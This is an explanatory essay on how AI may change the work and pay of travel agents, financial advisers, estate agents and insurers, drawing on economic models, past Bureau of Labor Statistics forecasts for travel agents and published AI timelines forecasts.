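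Taking responsibility when bookings go wrong may not need many people either. If one booking in 200 goes wrong and costs $600 to put right, a company can guarantee every booking for an average of $3 each. An AI company could offer such a guarantee and employ only a small team for emergencies. The protections that come with Meta's Muse don't yet cover a missed connection, but there is no technical barrier to adding that.

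Helping people in distress is harder to automate if they want to talk to a human. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Cowen's prediction that AI will change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. He thinks Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners might lose out, and he expects personal contact, charisma and social skills to become more valuable. Among financial advisers, that would favour those who are good at calming nervous clients over those who know the most tax law.

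Cowen offers this as a prediction and gives no data for it. He also estimates that 40% to 50% of the US economy will adjust very slowly, naming government, higher education, health care and nonprofits. He does not name travel agencies, brokers or insurers.

New kinds of advisory work may also appear. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson write that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, but that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills have lost value. A travel agent who loses clients to AI would probably not get one of the new jobs.

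### The case that AI will take more this time

Programmers have to write the rules a booking site follows, but much of an adviser's skill is hard to write down. An agent who has sent hundreds of older travellers through Lisbon airport may recognize a connection that is too tight without being able to state a formula. Autor and Thompson point out that AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write the formula. Complicated cases are therefore not safe from automation just because earlier software could not handle them.

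Autor and Thompson also warn that combining people with AI may be a passing stage. In chess and Go, teams of a human and a computer briefly beat both the best humans and the best computers, until the computers improved so much that the human partners no longer helped. Services that combine software with human financial advisers could likewise stop needing the advisers. But it can take 30 years to find out whether a retirement plan was good, whereas a chess game ends with a result that everyone accepts. Clients of these services are also paying partly for contact with a person.

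AI doesn't have to be excellent to win clients. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild writes that researchers often compare AI with an ideal adviser instead of the humans it might replace. Many of those humans recommended expensive funds or the wrong life insurance. Rothschild also distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that makes purchases, because mistakes matter more once the AI can commit the customer's money. Complicated advice may therefore move to AI well before complicated purchases do.

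The speed of AI adoption could make it harder on intermediaries than earlier automation was. Alderson argues that most travel agents failed to adapt even though they had ten years, and that AI is spreading much faster. Travellers booked less than 5% of travel online in 1999, whereas more than 40% of Americans were using large language models about two and a half years after GPT-4's release.

The first number counts sales, while the second counts people who use a technology for any purpose. In 1997 almost 40% of people in California, Virginia and Washington already used the internet, but hardly any of them booked trips on it. AI's lead is much smaller when both are measured the same way. Alderson may still be right about the direction, because people can use an AI assistant on a phone they already own, while many early internet users had to buy a computer first.

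AI could also lower pay by letting beginners do expert work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites a study of a customer support centre where an AI assistant made less skilled staff much more productive but barely helped experienced ones. A newly licensed insurance agent with a similar tool might be able to work out which risks a bakery needs to cover, which used to take years of practice.

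Knowledge is only part of what beginners lack, though. New estate agents earn little mostly because they have few past clients to recommend them, and an AI assistant that explains contracts doesn't fix that. Beginners using AI would push pay down more at firms that supply the customers, such as insurers' call centres.

### Opposite predictions for financial advisers

Under Autor and Thompson's theory, AI's effect on advisers' jobs and pay depends on which tasks it takes over. For example, an adviser might split a 40-hour week into 16 hours of forms and record-keeping, 14 hours of retirement and tax planning, and 10 hours of client meetings.

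| | AI takes the routine tasks | AI takes the expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Forms, records, meeting notes | Retirement and tax plans |
| What advisers still do | Planning and meetings | Forms, meetings, explaining the AI's plan |
| Who can do the job | Only people who can plan | Many more people |
| Pay | Rises | Falls |
| Jobs, relative to other occupations | Fall | Rise |
| Hours left per week for the same clients | 24 | 26 |

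The last row shows why the prediction of more jobs is fragile. If AI does the planning, each adviser can serve 54% more clients in a 40-hour week. To keep the same number of advisers busy, the share of American adults who use one would have to rise from about 27% to roughly 42%. That is possible if cheaper advice attracts people who could not afford it before, but those people could also ask the AI directly, as many already do.

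Losing tasks by itself lowers both pay and the number of jobs, which would offset some of the rise in pay in the first case and some of the rise in jobs in the second.

The same task can be routine for one worker and expert for another. In Autor and Thompson's example, writing basic code is a chore for a senior software engineer but the main skill of a junior one, so a tool that automates it can raise the senior's pay and lower the junior's. Drafting a standard retirement plan could likewise be routine for a senior financial adviser and skilled work for a junior. If software took over that work, juniors would lose the tasks they learn from, and firms would eventually run short of experienced advisers. Autor and Thompson expect new training arrangements to fill the gap, as residencies do in medicine and flight simulators do in aviation.

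The direction can also change over time. Amazon's inventory software took over the more skilled parts of warehouse work and left simple jobs for many people. The company is now trying to replace many of those people with robots, which could leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. The order might be reversed for advisers, with AI taking over the paperwork now and the planning in a few years, so their pay could rise for a while and then fall.

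### Firms where hard problems go up to experts

Ide and Talamàs model how firms divide work between people and AI. In their model, each worker takes on one problem at a time, and people differ only in how hard a problem they can solve. Workers pass problems they can't solve to an expert, who has to spend time answering.

Suppose each worker gets one problem a day, solves half of them, and passes the rest to an expert who takes half a day to answer each one. One expert can then support four workers. If the expert can solve 90% of problems, the team solves 3.6 a day on average. The same five people working separately would solve only 2.9.

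AI then adds a large supply of identical agents that can all solve the same share of problems. The table shows people's daily pay, calculated from Ide and Talamàs's equations, if each solved problem is worth $100. As in their charts, each answer takes half a day and people's abilities are spread evenly from solving nothing to solving everything.

| Problems the person can solve alone | No AI | AI solves 42.5% and works alone | AI solves 85% and works alone | AI solves 85% but only advises |
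|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 | $27 | $43 | $85 |
| 85% | $100 | $148 | $85 | $91 |
| All | $158 | $200 | $200 | $124 |

A weak AI that works alone hurts beginners because it competes with them and leads the best experts to supervise AI agents instead of helping human juniors. A stronger AI helps beginners by answering their questions cheaply, but it hurts the fairly good experts whose ability it matches. The very best experts gain in both cases because they can supervise large amounts of cheap AI work.

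If AI can only give advice, beginners get most of the benefit, and the best experts earn less because fewer people need their help. Total output is lower than with AI that works alone, so a government that restricts AI to advising would reduce inequality but give up some income.

This helps explain why the early evidence looks contradictory. Studies in which AI helped beginners most, such as the one at the support centre, tested assistants that only give advice. But Ide and Talamàs cite evidence that advertisements for office jobs needing little knowledge fell after ChatGPT appeared, while those for executives rose. The model predicts this pattern if employers treat AI as a cheap junior worker.

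The model fits an advisory firm or a call centre better than it fits a self-employed estate agent, and it leaves out customers who go straight to the AI. It also assumes that there is always more work to do. In a version without that assumption, everyone less capable than the AI becomes unemployed. That version may describe estate agents better, because AI won't make people move house much more often.

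The model also ranks people and AI on a single scale, so a more capable AI can solve everything that a less capable person can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets each solve problems that the other cannot. Firms then gain by having one try a problem before the other, and sometimes by combining what the two know. For example, an AI might know every flight to Lisbon, while the travel agent knows that a family's grandmother refuses to use a wheelchair. The agent is then useful even alongside a very capable AI, at least until the family gives the AI the same information.

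### Markets where AI agents search and bargain

Some customers may not need a firm at all. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider markets where buyers have AI agents that search, compare and negotiate for them. Their argument, which uses no equations, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the costs of using a market, such as finding prices and agreeing terms, shape how people organize business. If AI makes those costs very small, people who earn a living by doing this work for others lose much of their advantage.

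Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first in markets where people already hire human ones, such as property, financial advice and insurance. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* gives the example of someone finding and securing an apartment with an AI agent instead of a broker.

Human agents can charge a percentage of the purchase price partly because good ones are scarce. Copying software costs almost nothing, so AI agents should be much cheaper. If an AI agent could do a home buyer's searching and bargaining for $100, a human agent who charges $10,000 would have to offer something else worth $9,900. The gap would be smaller if AI agents with more computing power got better deals, because buyers would then pay for more computing power on expensive purchases.

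Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents sooner where their wishes are simple, which suggests that in home sales, sellers' agents are more at risk than buyers' agents. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to tell an AI, while a buyer may care about schools, light, noise, the commute and dozens of other things. British experience suggests the opposite, since most buyers there already manage without an agent while most sellers still hire one.

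Easy searching can also overwhelm sellers with enquiries. Suppose 100 buyers are looking at 200 homes. If each buyer contacts five sellers, the average seller gets two or three enquiries. If each buyer's AI agent contacts all 200, every seller gets 100, which would take almost 17 hours to answer at ten minutes each. Sellers would need AI agents of their own, or they would start charging for enquiries. A human agent who brings only serious buyers might then become more useful.

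Sellers may also hide charges from AI agents or keep the agents out, as United has done. Rothschild expects agents that deal directly with a company's systems to replace those that click through websites built for people. That would give sellers more control over the terms. Large platforms could also restrict which agents can communicate with them and keep their hold on customers. Human intermediaries would then lose work, but buyers and sellers would still pay a company in the middle, as British car insurers pay comparison sites.

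### How official forecasts for travel agents did

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has forecast the effect of online booking on travel agents for years, so its record gives some idea of how predictable such changes are.

| Forecast up to | Starting number of jobs | Expected change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than 85,580, around 2007 | +1% | 74,100 in 2014, down at least 13% |
| 2024 | 74,100 in 2014 | −12%, to about 65,400 | 61,500 in 2025, down 17% |
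| 2035 | 61,500 in 2025 | 0%, to 61,700 | Not yet known |

Skift's *Every Cliche Travel Agents Wish Would Be True About Their Profession* includes the bureau's forecast to 2016. The bureau expected demand for exotic and customized trips, and more travel by businesses and retired people, to make up for the simple bookings that moved online. This is the argument that people will keep the hard work. Agents did keep some of it, but it didn't make up for what they lost.

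Skift doesn't give the starting number, but it must have been higher than the 2007 payroll count of 85,580, which leaves out the self-employed. The financial crisis, which few forecasters predicted, caused part of the forecast's error. But the jobs had not come back by 2014, five years after the recession ended.

Travel Weekly reported the bureau's next forecast, a loss of 8,700 jobs. The article gave the starting year as 2012, but the numbers fit the bureau's 2014 count. This time the bureau attributed the expected loss to online research and mobile booking, and advised agents to specialize. The actual loss by 2025 was 12,600 jobs, so the bureau correctly predicted a decline but forecast only about two thirds of it.

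It was also partly lucky, because travel agency jobs were growing and the forecast looked wrong until the pandemic stopped most travel.

The bureau currently forecasts no change because it again expects opposing forces to cancel out. It thinks demand for personal recommendations will hold up, while AI tools may let more travellers plan their own trips and let agents do administrative work faster. This forecast may be right, but a similar one was badly wrong when the last big technology was spreading.

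### How much depends on the speed of AI progress

The models above assume that AI leaves some problems for people to solve. Ide and Talamàs find that, under the settings in the table, the best experts always gain from AI that works alone, as long as it can't solve every problem. If it can, even the best experts lose. So the date when AI matches top human experts matters a great deal, and forecasters disagree about it.

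In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They moved their forecasts earlier after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

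In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of his evidence is AI's rapid progress on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics. That is weaker evidence about advice, where a good answer is much harder to recognize. But Patel argues that AI will first automate AI research, and that faster research will then improve AI at everything else, so his argument doesn't depend on progress in mathematics carrying over directly to fields like pension advice.

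In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so even on his slower forecast, human advisers would have only about 14 years.

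Capable AI may not change jobs at once, because airlines can block AI agents, states can require a licence, and customers may stay with an adviser they like. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that future jobs will be radically different. Autor and Thompson were highly confident that most adults in 2030 would still work in jobs broadly like today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050.

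Erdil's timetable leaves time for another gradual decline like that of travel agents, with specialists moving to harder cases while AI improves. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could be better than people at those cases within two years. Advisers would then have to rely on customers who prefer a person, laws that require one, and physical work such as showing a house.
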